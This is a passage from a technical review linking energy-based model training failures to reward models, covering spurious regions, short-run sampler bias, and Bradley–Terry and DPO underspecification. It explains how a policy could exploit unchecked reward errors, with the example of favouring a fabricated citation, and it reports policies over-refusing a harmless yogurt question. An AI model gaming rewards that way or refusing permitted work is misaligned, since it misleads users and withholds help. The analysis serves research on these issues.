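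Adding noise to the data helps by filling the gaps between clusters. For a noised mixture, the score at a point is an average of the components' scores, with weights that depend on the mixing proportions. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) derives this formula and reports that diffusion models, which train on many noise levels, recover the proportions accurately. Training at any single noise level can still fail. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for mixtures of regression models, that at a fixed noise level the gradient for the mixing weight vanishes as the components separate.

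*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) adds a second loss that trains the model to identify which noise level a sample came from. The model's answer depends on the energies themselves as well as their slopes, so changing the proportions changes the loss. The paper proves that only the true distribution minimizes the two losses together.

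### Unnoticed empty modes

*Contrastive Topographic Models* (Osindero, 2004), a thesis on models of the visual cortex, lists "Unnoticed Empty Modes" among the possible complications of contrastive divergence. An empty mode is a low-energy region that the sampler would need many moves to reach from any data point. Short chains that start at the data are unlikely to enter it, so the trained model may give it high probability.

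Osindero suggests two safeguards. One is to mix in occasional updates based on very long chains that start from a broad distribution. The other is to compare, after training, the energies of the data with the energies reached by long and thorough sampling. In the five-state example, this comparison would show the data at energy 0 and most samples at −2.

The thesis also reports that such failures didn't seem to occur in practice, because weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, appeared to be enough to prevent them. In one experiment, contrastive divergence separated 16 mixed music recordings about as well as training with the exact gradient. But the density in that experiment has a single peak whatever its parameters, so unlike a neural network with many layers, it could not have an empty mode.

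There is now stronger theoretical support for contrastive divergence. In *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms*, Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) study exponential families, which are models whose energy is a linear function of their parameters. They prove that the error can shrink as 1/√n with n data points, the best possible rate. With enough sampling steps, the variance of an averaged estimate is within a factor of four of the theoretical minimum.

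The proof assumes that the model family contains the true distribution and that the chains approach equilibrium at a guaranteed minimum rate for every parameter value. Glaser and colleagues warn that this rate can be close to zero when a distribution has several modes. So the result is compatible with the five-state example, where the sampler needs about 360 steps to halve its distance from equilibrium.

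Spurious regions can also lie between data points. In *Free Energy Manifold*, Park and Matsumoto (2026) trained a network to give each class of data its own energy function. One class had two separate clusters, and the network also gave low energy to the gap between them, where it had no training signal. By symmetry, a point in the middle of the gap should have been equally likely to belong to any of the three classes. The network confidently assigned it to the class with two clusters, because the energy there was only 13 units higher than at the clusters, while the energy differences between classes were 80 to 128 units.

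The remedy was to draw random points from a box somewhat larger than the data and train the network to be undecided about them. In five dimensions, the KL divergence from the correct answer at the midpoint fell from 17.3 to an average of 0.06. But the required penalty strength rose from 0.3 in two dimensions to 55 in eleven, which suggests the method may work poorly for text, where there are far more possible outputs.

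### Energy spikes in variational Monte Carlo

The clearest record of a spurious region forming during training comes from quantum physics. Variational Monte Carlo is a method for finding the lowest-energy state of a system of many particles. A neural network represents the wave function ψ, which gives each configuration x a probability proportional to |ψ(x)|². Markov chains, called walkers, sample configurations from this distribution, and training adjusts the network to lower the average energy of the samples. This is energy in the physical sense, while the EBM energy of a configuration corresponds to −log |ψ(x)|².

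In *Understanding and eliminating spurious modes in variational Monte Carlo using collective variables*, Zhang, Webber and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on a ring of 100 magnetic spins whose lowest-energy state favours neighbours that point in opposite directions. They repeated the training 20 times, with 100 walkers in each run. The estimated energy fell close to the correct value, but in 9 of the runs it then jumped and stayed high, sometimes for thousands of updates.

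One spike came from a single walker. At update 2,236, that walker moved from a configuration of mostly alternating spins to one with two large blocks of aligned spins. The network gave the new configuration a much higher probability, although its physical energy was far above the minimum. Only two other walkers made the same move, at updates 2,241 and 2,332.

By update 400, all the walkers had moved to the alternating side, and nothing constrained the network's probabilities on the other side after that. Other updates raised those probabilities as a side effect, and a spurious region grew there unnoticed for a long time until it was large enough for a walker to reach. Training began to lower the region's probability once walkers were inside it, but another spurious region formed later in the same run.

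A training run without spikes could still develop a spurious region. Zhang and colleagues took the 11 networks that had trained smoothly, held their parameters fixed and ran the walkers for much longer. Five of the 11 then produced spikes. Including the nine runs that had spiked during training, at least 14 of the 20 had developed a spurious region.

More sampling did not reliably prevent spikes. With 500 walkers, they still occurred in 5 of 20 runs, and in 12 of 20 when the ring had 200 spins. Parallel tempering, which runs extra chains at higher temperatures to help the sampler cross barriers, made the spikes shorter but more frequent. It could carry walkers into a spurious region that already existed, but a region that was still forming held too little probability to affect the updates.

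A penalty based on physical knowledge worked. Before training, the researchers prepared a fixed pool of configurations ranging from fully alternating to fully aligned, and during training they penalised the network for giving high probability to the implausible ones. The average error fell from about 0.005 per spin to 0.000008. The penalty failed if it was too weak or if the cutoff between plausible and implausible configurations was badly placed.

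Unlike an EBM trained on data, variational Monte Carlo has no dataset. The network supplies its own samples, so gaps in a dataset can't have caused the spurious region. The laws of physics also give the exact energy of any configuration, so the error became visible as a spike as soon as one walker entered the region. EBMs trained on data and reward models have no such formula to check against. If a policy enters a region where the reward model is wrong, the only visible sign is a higher reward. The comparison with reward models is an inference, but the experiment does show that a neural network can develop a large error in a region because training has stopped sampling it.

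### Spurious minima and the amount of data

In Pham's diffusion models, adding training data made spurious minima more common before it made them rare. The simplest of these models learned from points on a circle. With 2 training points, the learned energy has its minima at those points. With 9, new minima appear where there is no training point, and their energy is lower than that of the training points nearby. With 1,000, the minima merge into a continuous valley around the whole circle.

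The energy function that Pham uses to explain the pattern is

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β ‖x − ξ‖²)

where the sum runs over the training points ξ, and β is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the KL penalty. Each point digs its own well. When only two points are present and they lie closer together than √(2/β), their wells merge into one, and the minimum is halfway between them, at a place that matches neither. With endlessly many points on the circle and a low temperature, the energy approaches (R − 1)², where R is the distance from the centre. It is then equally low all the way round.

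In the image models, Pham counted a generated image as spurious if it had near-duplicates among the model's other outputs but none in the training set. One example was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model whose training images showed shirts with two sleeves or none. For photographs of churches, spurious images were most common when the training set had 4,896 images. Larger networks could memorise more, so their transition away from memorisation came at larger training sets.

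These minima form close to the data, where neighbouring examples interfere with one another, so their origin differs from that of state 5 in the row of five. Pham regards them as an early sign of generalisation rather than a defect. More examples remove them by filling the gaps. But more examples from the same circle provide no information about distant parts of the plane, where Pham notes that the learned energy may differ from the ideal one even with a large dataset. By the same reasoning, more comparisons of the usual kind should improve a reward model near the responses they cover, but may not correct its errors on very different responses.

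## What goes wrong when the training sampler does not converge

Sampling can also distort the energy in places the chains do visit. Training with a short-run sampler treats the samples as if they followed the model's distribution, and adjusts the energy until they look like the data when the chain stops. If the chain later runs for longer, it continues to outputs with lower energy, which may look nothing like the data.

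### Realistic samples from a bad energy

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried a training scheme they call "apparently wrong". Their energy function was a convolutional network. At every update they started new chains from images of random noise, ran them for between 5 and 100 Langevin steps, and used the results as negative samples. After training, 100 steps from fresh noise produced realistic faces.

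They describe the result as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". The sampler is wrong because it stops too early, and the model is wrong because it learned from that sampler. They therefore keep the sampler and discard the energy, which serves only to guide the chain for a fixed number of steps. The short chain is also useful for interpolation because its result, unlike a converged chain's, still depends on the starting noise, so blending two noise images gradually turns one face into another.

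In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) ran such chains for longer. They trained an energy function on photographs of flowers, again with 100 steps from noise, and then started long runs from real photographs. The photographs turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy than the training data, so the model gives most of its probability to images that do not look like flowers. They report the same defect in all earlier convolutional EBMs, where short runs had hidden it.

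Here a chain that starts at a real photograph reaches the bad images if it runs long enough, whereas in the five-state example a barrier separated the spurious state from the data.

### Two axes of training

Nijkamp and colleagues' 2020 paper describes each training update by two properties. One is the energy difference

d = (average energy of the data) − (average energy of the negative samples)

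Every update lowers the energy of the data and raises that of the samples. If d is negative, the data already have lower energy than the samples, so the update widens the gap. This expansion tends to make the energy steeper, which helps the next samples reach lower energy. If d is positive, the update narrows the gap. This contraction tends to flatten the energy. In stable training, expansion and contraction alternate and d stays near zero.

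The other property is whether the chains converge, that is, whether the negative samples follow the distribution the energy defines. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the energy difference d alone governs the stability of training and the quality of short-run images. Convergence determines whether long-run images are realistic. A developer who watches only d can therefore see stable training and good short-run images while the chains never come close to the model's distribution.

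The table compares the settings that produced each outcome.

| | Non-convergent training | Convergent training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each chain | Fresh noise | Where an earlier chain stopped |
| Langevin steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Random noise per step | None | 0.015, for pixel values from −1 to 1 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Short-run images | Realistic | Realistic |
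| Long-run images | Oversaturated | Realistic |

The noise setting matters most. Without enough noise, adding steps doesn't make the chain converge. The network adjusts the slope of its energy so that the chain moves in a nearly straight path from a noise image to a realistic one in the number of steps available. If the developer doubles the number of steps, the network learns a slope that makes each step about half as long, and the chain still ends just as it reaches realistic images.

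Stronger noise prevents this because the network has to balance the slope against random movement that the developer controls. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend noise about as large as the data's standard deviation in its narrowest direction. With the right noise, chains that start from scratch need about 20,000 steps per update to converge. Persistent chains reduce this to 500 because each continues from an image that is already plausible. The researchers kept 10,000 such images and updated 100 at a time.

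Persistent chains alone were not enough. With weak noise, the energy tended to flatten toward a constant. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, also seemed to prevent a realistic steady state. So did ordinary stochastic gradient descent with too high a learning rate.

In these experiments, Nijkamp and colleagues count long chains as approximately converged even if they can't cross between modes, provided they started from data or persistent images. A long run that produces realistic images therefore shows that the energy is sound near where the chains started, but it doesn't rule out an isolated spurious region elsewhere.

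### Why a short run can match the data

The 2019 paper argued that short-run samples can match the data's average features even when the distribution defined by the energy doesn't. *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models* (Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this claim. After k steps, the average of any quantity over the chains equals its average under the model plus a correction. The correction depends on the energy, the starting distribution and k, and it disappears only when k is much larger than the mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs to become nearly independent of its starting point.

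Training stops changing the energy when the average derivatives of the energy with respect to its parameters are the same over the data and the k-step samples. The learned energy then compensates for the sampler's failure to converge. New samples reproduce the data's averages if they are drawn with the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps, but generally not otherwise. Other properties of the samples may still be wrong, because training matches only these averages.

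One of their models is simple enough to solve exactly. In one dimension, its energy is

E(x) = Jx²/2

where training has to learn J. The model's distribution is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/J, so if the data have variance c, the correct value is J = 1/c. If the chains start with variance v₀ and follow Langevin dynamics for a time k, their variance is

v(k) = v₀ exp(−2Jk) + (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J

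The first term is what remains of the starting distribution, and the second is the variance that the energy and the noise have produced together. The derivative of the energy with respect to J is x²/2, so training matches the variance, changing J until v(k) = c.

Suppose the data have variance 1 and the chains start much too spread out, with variance 100. Solving the equation gives the following values.

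| Sampling time in training | Learned J | Variance at that time | Variance at twice that time | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct J is 1, but training with a sampling time of 1 gives a J of 2.55, because only a steep energy can pull the chains in quickly enough. The samples have exactly the right variance at time 1, but if sampling continues, it falls to 0.40 by time 2. Only the longest sampling time gives nearly the correct energy.

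In the first three rows, J multiplied by the sampling time stays between 2.3 and 2.9, so giving the chains more time mostly produces a gentler slope, as it did in the image networks. Reducing the standard deviation from 10 to 1 by pull alone would require a product of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

The direction of the error depends on where the chains start. If they all start at zero instead, the samples are too narrow at first, and training learns an energy that is too flat. With a sampling time of k = 0.6, the long-run variance is 3.2. Agoritsas and colleagues prove that a valid solution exists only if k exceeds (c − v₀)/2. Here the limit is 0.5, and below it J becomes negative and training diverges.

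In every row of the table, the energy is lowest at zero, where the data are densest, so this model has no spurious region. Only the steepness of its energy is wrong. In more complicated models, the same kind of error can produce bad outputs. In two-dimensional experiments, Nijkamp and colleagues found some learned densities that were too sharply concentrated, and they regard oversaturated images as the higher-dimensional form of this problem.

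Agoritsas and colleagues also tested the prediction on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using 150 sampling steps from random starts. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. Scores were best at 150 steps and worsened when the chains ran longer. The theory predicts that earlier in training, the best stopping time can differ from the number of sampling steps used to train the network, but that it moves toward that number as training proceeds.

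In another experiment, they showed that a model can produce good samples even when its energy is inaccurate. They generated data from a 7-by-7 grid of magnetic spins with known interactions, then trained a model to recover those interactions. Training with one sampling step per update gave samples as good as training with 50 steps, but the resulting estimates of the interactions were very poor.

### A mixing time that grows during training

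A number of steps that is enough early in training may be too few later. In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) measured the mixing time as training progressed. They studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which are EBMs with one layer of units for the data and one layer of hidden units. They trained these models on nine datasets, including MNIST's handwritten digits, for about 200,000 updates. Each chain started from a random state and ran for a fixed number of steps.

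On MNIST, the mixing time rose as the model learned, even though the training settings stayed the same. Ten sampling steps were no longer enough for the chains to converge after about 1,000 updates, 500 steps after about 10,000, and 10,000 steps after about 100,000. Once the mixing time exceeded the number of steps, the models became fitted to the length of the training chains, and their samples were best when the user ran the sampler for that same number of steps.

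A model trained with 10 sampling steps per update produced recognisable digits in about the right proportions when sampled for 10 steps, but too many 1s when sampled for much longer. This is a milder failure than oversaturated images of flowers, because each image may still look like a digit even though the overall distribution is wrong.

Contrastive divergence, which starts its chains at the data, did worse on this test. A model trained this way with 10 steps per update produced no digits from random starts, even after 100,000 sampling steps. Yet it gave the data a higher estimated likelihood than the model trained with chains from random starts did. A model trained with persistent chains, also with 10 steps per update, produced digits, but only after very long runs.

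Decelle and colleagues suggest checking convergence by starting one set of chains at the data and another at random states. The sampler has run for long enough only when both sets give the same stable statistics. They also found that when the sampler had not converged during training, the likelihood of the generated samples passed that of the real data after about as many sampling steps as each training update had used, and kept rising. They interpret samples that score much better than the data as a sign of poor learning.

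### Aligning long runs with short ones

A later method fixes much of this problem without running 20,000 steps per update. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) split training into two phases in *Stochastic Security*. They used Adam for the first 50,000 batches of images, which gave realistic short-run samples but very unrealistic long-run ones. They then switched to stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate for another 100,000 batches. The long-run images gradually came to resemble the short-run images, which changed very little.

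Each update used 100 Langevin steps on persistent images. Hill and colleagues report that the method needed 20% of the compute used by the earlier convergent training. A control model with the same network, trained with Adam throughout, remained non-convergent.

They tested the energy by using it to clean images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier. Each image went through 1,500 Langevin steps before classification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84% on unaltered images and 79% on images altered to fool the classifier alone, compared with 0% on the altered images without cleaning. Accuracy was 55% against a stronger attack designed for the cleaning and classifier together. The control model couldn't reach high accuracy even on unaltered images, because its long runs oversaturated them.

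Like the earlier long runs, this test can miss distant spurious regions, because a chain that starts from a photograph may not reach them in 1,500 steps. The defence works because chains stay near their starting image for a long time, and Hill and colleagues note that full mixing would turn images of one class into images of another. The method does improve the energy around real images.

A better sampler can expose a flawed energy function without a much longer run. In *Hamiltonian Dynamics with Non-Newtonian Momentum for Rapid Sampling*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021) developed a deterministic sampler that avoids the random wandering of Langevin dynamics. They applied it to an existing image model and, within 200 gradient evaluations, found samples with much lower energy than the model's training sampler reached with the same number. An energy function checked with one sampler can still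 give unexpected results with another.

They also trained two models on CIFAR-10, one with each sampler. Both used persistent images, and by the end of training both sets looked reasonable. The difference showed only in new chains started from noise and run for 15,000 evaluations, where the model trained with the new sampler produced markedly more realistic images.

### Energy-based models in 2025 and 2026

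Newer training methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a much larger EBM with 40 sampling steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its best FID was 3.82, better than diffusion models of similar size achieved without guidance, a technique that improves quality but reduces variety.

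That score came at 60 steps, so the model benefits from running somewhat past its training length. With more steps, individual images became sharper and more typical of their class, but the FID worsened as the samples concentrated on the most probable kinds of image and lost variety. The older models had lost realism instead. The longest trajectories shown have 120 steps, three times the training length, so it's unclear what thousands of steps would produce.

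Lee and colleagues can run chains for longer when generating images, but they return only the state at step 40, the training length, to the store of persistent images, so that the store stays matched to training. They also add a term to the loss that encourages the sampler to reach varied, low-energy outputs. They still describe the sampler as biased, partly because they tune the step size and the noise separately.

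*Optimizing the Unknown* (2025) uses a short-run EBM to guide a search for good solutions and acknowledges a "non-negligible gap" between the samples and the model. *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (Kubo and Goto, 2025) uses a fast sampler whose output corresponds to an unknown temperature. The method estimates that temperature and adjusts the model to match it. It outperformed conventional training on synthetic data from disordered magnets.

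Hnybida and Verret (*Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models*, 2026) argue that models trained with short, repeatedly restarted chains are not true energy-based models of the data. They show that the error from imperfect sampling with persistent chains equals the excess work in a corresponding physical process, which is the energy wasted when a system is changed too quickly to stay in equilibrium. Changing the model more slowly reduces the error, but eliminating it this way would take infinite time. For a bell curve of fixed width, they derive a learning-rate schedule that minimises the waste in a finite time. The analysis assumes continuous updates and exact averages.

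They also call persistent-chain models the only convergent ones, which is too strong. In the earlier experiments, Nijkamp and colleagues could get convergence from fresh noise with about 20,000 steps, and their persistent chains failed when the sampling noise was too weak.

### What carries over to reward models

An energy learned with a short-run sampler is valid only when used with that sampler. These experiments concern images, digits and spins, so extending this finding to reward models is an inference. The mechanism also doesn't transfer directly, because a standard reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. No sampling chain runs during training, so the model's scores have no chain length to compensate for.

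But developers can create a similar dependence when they choose settings. If they try several reward models, penalty strengths and stopping points, and keep the combination whose responses people like best, they have tested the reward model only with a particular optimiser and amount of training. The good responses don't show that the reward model would remain a good target under a longer run or a stronger optimiser. For example, a check using the best of 16 responses covers a divergence of at most about 1.8 nats from the reference policy, so it provides little evidence about a policy trained to 10 nats.

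The dependence could more closely resemble the one in EBMs if developers repeatedly train a policy for a short time, collect comparisons of its responses and update the reward model. The new comparisons would correct the scores of responses the policy produces in that time. The scores of responses it would reach only with further training could remain uncorrected, and a longer run in the final round might then produce those responses.

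The warning sign that Decelle and colleagues describe is harder to use for reward models. An EBM is supposed to reproduce its data, so samples that score much better than the data are suspicious. But reinforcement learning aims to produce responses that score better than those in the training comparisons, so higher scores alone are not a warning.

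## Which parts of a reward function preference data leave unchecked

A reward model's errors depend on which responses its training comparisons contain.

### The Bradley–Terry gradient

For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

With E = −r, its gradient is

∇L = w · (∇E(x, y⁺) − ∇E(x, y⁻)), with w = 1 − σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

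The weight w, which is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, sets the size of each training step. If the chosen response already leads by 3 points, w is 0.05 and the step is small, but w rises to 0.95 if the chosen response trails by 3 points.

| | Maximum likelihood for an EBM | Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy falls for | Data examples | Chosen responses |
| Energy rises for | Samples from the model | Rejected responses |
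| Source of the raised outputs | The distribution that the energy defines | Whichever language models wrote the comparison data |
| Weight on each pair | 1 | Probability the model gave to the wrong choice |
| The two effects cancel when | Samples match the data on average | Predicted preferences match the annotators' |

The Bradley–Terry formula can be written as exp(r⁺)/(exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)), which is an energy-based model over only two responses. Its partition function has two terms, so preference training is exact maximum likelihood for that model and needs no sampler. Reinforcement learning then uses the same scores in the optimal policy π*, whose partition function sums over every possible response. Judging from the formulas, preference training never checks this larger sum.

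The rejected responses often come from a different model than the one being trained. For example, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used dialogue comparisons whose responses came from a 52-billion-parameter model, but trained PaLM 2 XXS as the policy. Even when the reference policy writes the responses, they are not samples from π*, because π* doesn't exist until the reward model does.

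*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's preferences exactly, some training objectives have the same optimum however developers sample the responses. The paper calls this invariance fragile because it relies on the formula being right. The invariance also assumes unlimited data, and no amount of data helps with responses that developers never sample.

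### Two reward functions that fit the same comparisons

Suppose annotators compare three answers to a factual question. Answer A contains two correct facts, B contains one and C contains none. A fourth answer, D, is not in any comparison. It contains no correct facts but cites an invented study. One reward function gives 1 point per correct fact. Another does the same but adds 5 points for a citation. The table uses β = 1 and a reference policy made up for this example.

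| Answer | π_ref | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | π* under reward 1 | π* under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 2 | 47.1% | 32.0% |
| B | 50% | 1 | 1 | 43.3% | 29.5% |
| C | 29% | 0 | 0 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| D | 1% | 0 | 5 | 0.3% | 32.2% |

Both functions predict that annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time, so they have the same training loss and accuracy on any held-out comparison of A, B and C. But under reward 2, the optimal policy outputs D, which cites the invented study, nearly a third of the time. Maximum likelihood training would draw D as a negative sample equally often and raise its energy, whereas Bradley–Terry training never adjusts it.

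Wu (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, shows that comparisons give unique score estimates under a condition Ford published in 1957, once a constraint such as a fixed total prevents adding the same constant to every score. Ford's condition is that however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that beat one in the other. A prompt with a single comparison can't meet this condition because the rejected response has beaten nothing. If the two responses' scores were free parameters, the loss would keep falling as the gap between them grew.

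If the compared responses fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change how well the rewards fit the data. Score matching similarly leaves the proportions of separate clusters undetermined. Such a constant affects the policy if it is added to the rewards of only some responses to a prompt, but not if it is added to all of them.

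A reward model computes all its scores with one network, so it doesn't have a separate free parameter for every response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the simplest version, in which a pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a list of features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, η·φ(x, y). Bradley–Terry training is then logistic regression on the feature differences φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). If the chosen and rejected responses never differ in some feature, its weight gets no gradient and keeps its initial value. In the example, the citation feature is 0 in every compared answer, so weights of 0 and 5 fit the data equally well.

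In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too, and even this weight's effect can shift as a side effect of fitting other responses. The reward for an unseen response therefore depends on the initial network, its architecture and how it generalises from the comparisons.

Even when comparisons connect two responses, they can also leave the reward gap between them poorly determined. Near 0% and 100%, a small change in preference probability corresponds to a large change in reward. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options, i, j and k. Two models learn that j beats k 98% of the time. One learns that i beats k 99.99% of the time, and the other learns 98.01%, a difference that would hardly show in an accuracy test. For the unseen comparison of i with j, the formula then gives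 i a 99.5% chance of winning in the first model and 50% in the second.

### Ranking and probability

One objection to the comparison with EBMs is that a reward model is trained only to rank responses, not to define a probability distribution. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work and the Bradley–Terry formula isn't necessary.

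Only the order of the scores matters for best-of-N sampling, because it picks the highest-scoring response. The optimum of KL-regularised training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. If reward 1 in the table gave A 10 points instead of 2, the ranking would be the same, but the optimal policy would produce A 99.96% of the time instead of 47%. The formula for π* exponentiates the scores, so they act as energies even if the reward model's designers did not intend them to.

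Bradley–Terry scores have a natural scale for this purpose, because at β = 1, π* multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by the odds that annotators prefer it. A 73% preference multiplies them by 2.7. At β = 0.1, the same preference multiplies them by about 22,000, so the policy can favor a response far more strongly than the annotators did.

A ranker also has to rank the responses that optimisation finds. Reward 2 wrongly ranks D above A, and the comparisons contain no evidence against that ranking. Unseen responses therefore remain a problem even if we give up the probabilistic interpretation.

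### Disagreement between trained reward models

If preference data leave part of the reward function undetermined, reward models trained on the same data should agree on familiar responses and disagree on others. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

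On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But their scores diverged when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of several responses. That model scored its pick highly, since selecting the top score favours overestimates. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the pick much lower than models from the same pretraining run as the picker, and this gap remained at every size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time.

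As reinforcement learning on the summarization task progressed, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less correlated, especially with a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the preference data underspecify the reward on such outputs. The result matches the prediction, although disagreement shows only that some of the models are wrong. Models that agree can still share an error, which averaging them would not remove.

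More recent models behave similarly. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from Gemma 2B on the same data with identical settings. The models' scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of this spread on a single answer could come from the free constant, which doesn't affect the policy. They also trained 80 GPT-2 policies on the ten models' average score, and estimated a 29% chance that such a policy did worse than the reference policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

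Ranking many responses to one prompt removes the free constant. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons, loss and settings. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

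The gap was widest at the start of training. With 77,000 comparisons it narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models' probabilities for these words before any reward training, so it came from initialisation. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma seemed to take around 100,000 comparisons or more, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

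The experiment shows that scores can keep a trace of the initial network after preference training. It doesn't show a spurious region in either reward model, because "love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports another trace in longer text, where reward models rate responses written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This preference remains after separating the models by training data.

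Reward models can also disagree about a response that is plainly bad. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy emphasis on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used to train the policies gave these refusals positive scores, while a reward model not used in training gave them negative scores. This comparison is less controlled than one between reward models that differ only in random seed. One possible cause is that annotators preferred refusals when requests were harmful, and the first reward model's training data had too few comparisons showing that refusing a harmless request is bad.

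### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π* rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out the next step, which is to substitute this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy π that training will adjust gives the loss

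L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward, and its negative serves as the energy. The gradient is

∇L = −βw · (∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x))

where w is again the probability given to the wrong choice. DPO is therefore the same contrastive learning with the policy as its own energy function, and the negative samples still come from a fixed dataset.

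Unlike rewards, the policy's probabilities have to add up to one. The loss depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio, so both can fall while the loss decreases. If the chosen response goes from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the ratio of chosen to rejected rises tenfold. The 29% of total probability they lose moves to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

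*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) proves that if some response never appears in the comparisons, then whenever the DPO loss has a minimiser, it has more than one. The two optimal policies in the table of answers A to D are an example. The ratios among A, B and C are the same in both, so both have exactly the same DPO loss, although one gives D a probability of 0.3% and the other 32.2%. Only one minimiser of the DPO loss can match the optimum of RLHF under the true reward.

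The theorem is about which solutions the loss permits, and training may not reach the bad ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) objects to an earlier argument about DPO because the argument changes parameters that receive no samples, and gradient-based training wouldn't change them. If each response had its own adjustable score, training on other responses would never change D's score. But responses in a language model share parameters, so training on others can change D's probability. The same can happen to D's score in a reward model.

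Hong and colleagues looked for the effect by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. People would almost never prefer such answers, so their implicit rewards should be far below those of ordinary rejected responses, but after DPO training they were not. This error in the implicit reward may do little harm to the policy, because a response with an implicit reward of zero is as unlikely as it was under the reference policy, which would rarely answer the wrong question.

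The error could matter more if developers used the implicit reward to train another model. Christian and colleagues found that the raw log ratio between two language models can give extreme scores to "junk" tokens that neither model would output, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. To avoid this, they weighted each score by the token's average probability under the two models. A second policy with a different reference might produce such outputs more readily, but this is an inference they did not test.

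Hong and colleagues propose fitting an energy-based model over all possible responses, which has a unique solution. Its partition function is too large to compute, so they approximate it by adding mismatched answers to DPO as extra negatives. With two of these per comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 17.4% to 19.2%. With six it was 16.6%, and with mismatched answers as the only negatives it was 9.4%. Easy negatives seem to help only alongside hard ones, just as an energy-based model learns little from noise that is easy to recognise. AlpacaEval measures general quality, so these results don't show whether the method removed spurious regions.

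### Type I and Type II reward hacking

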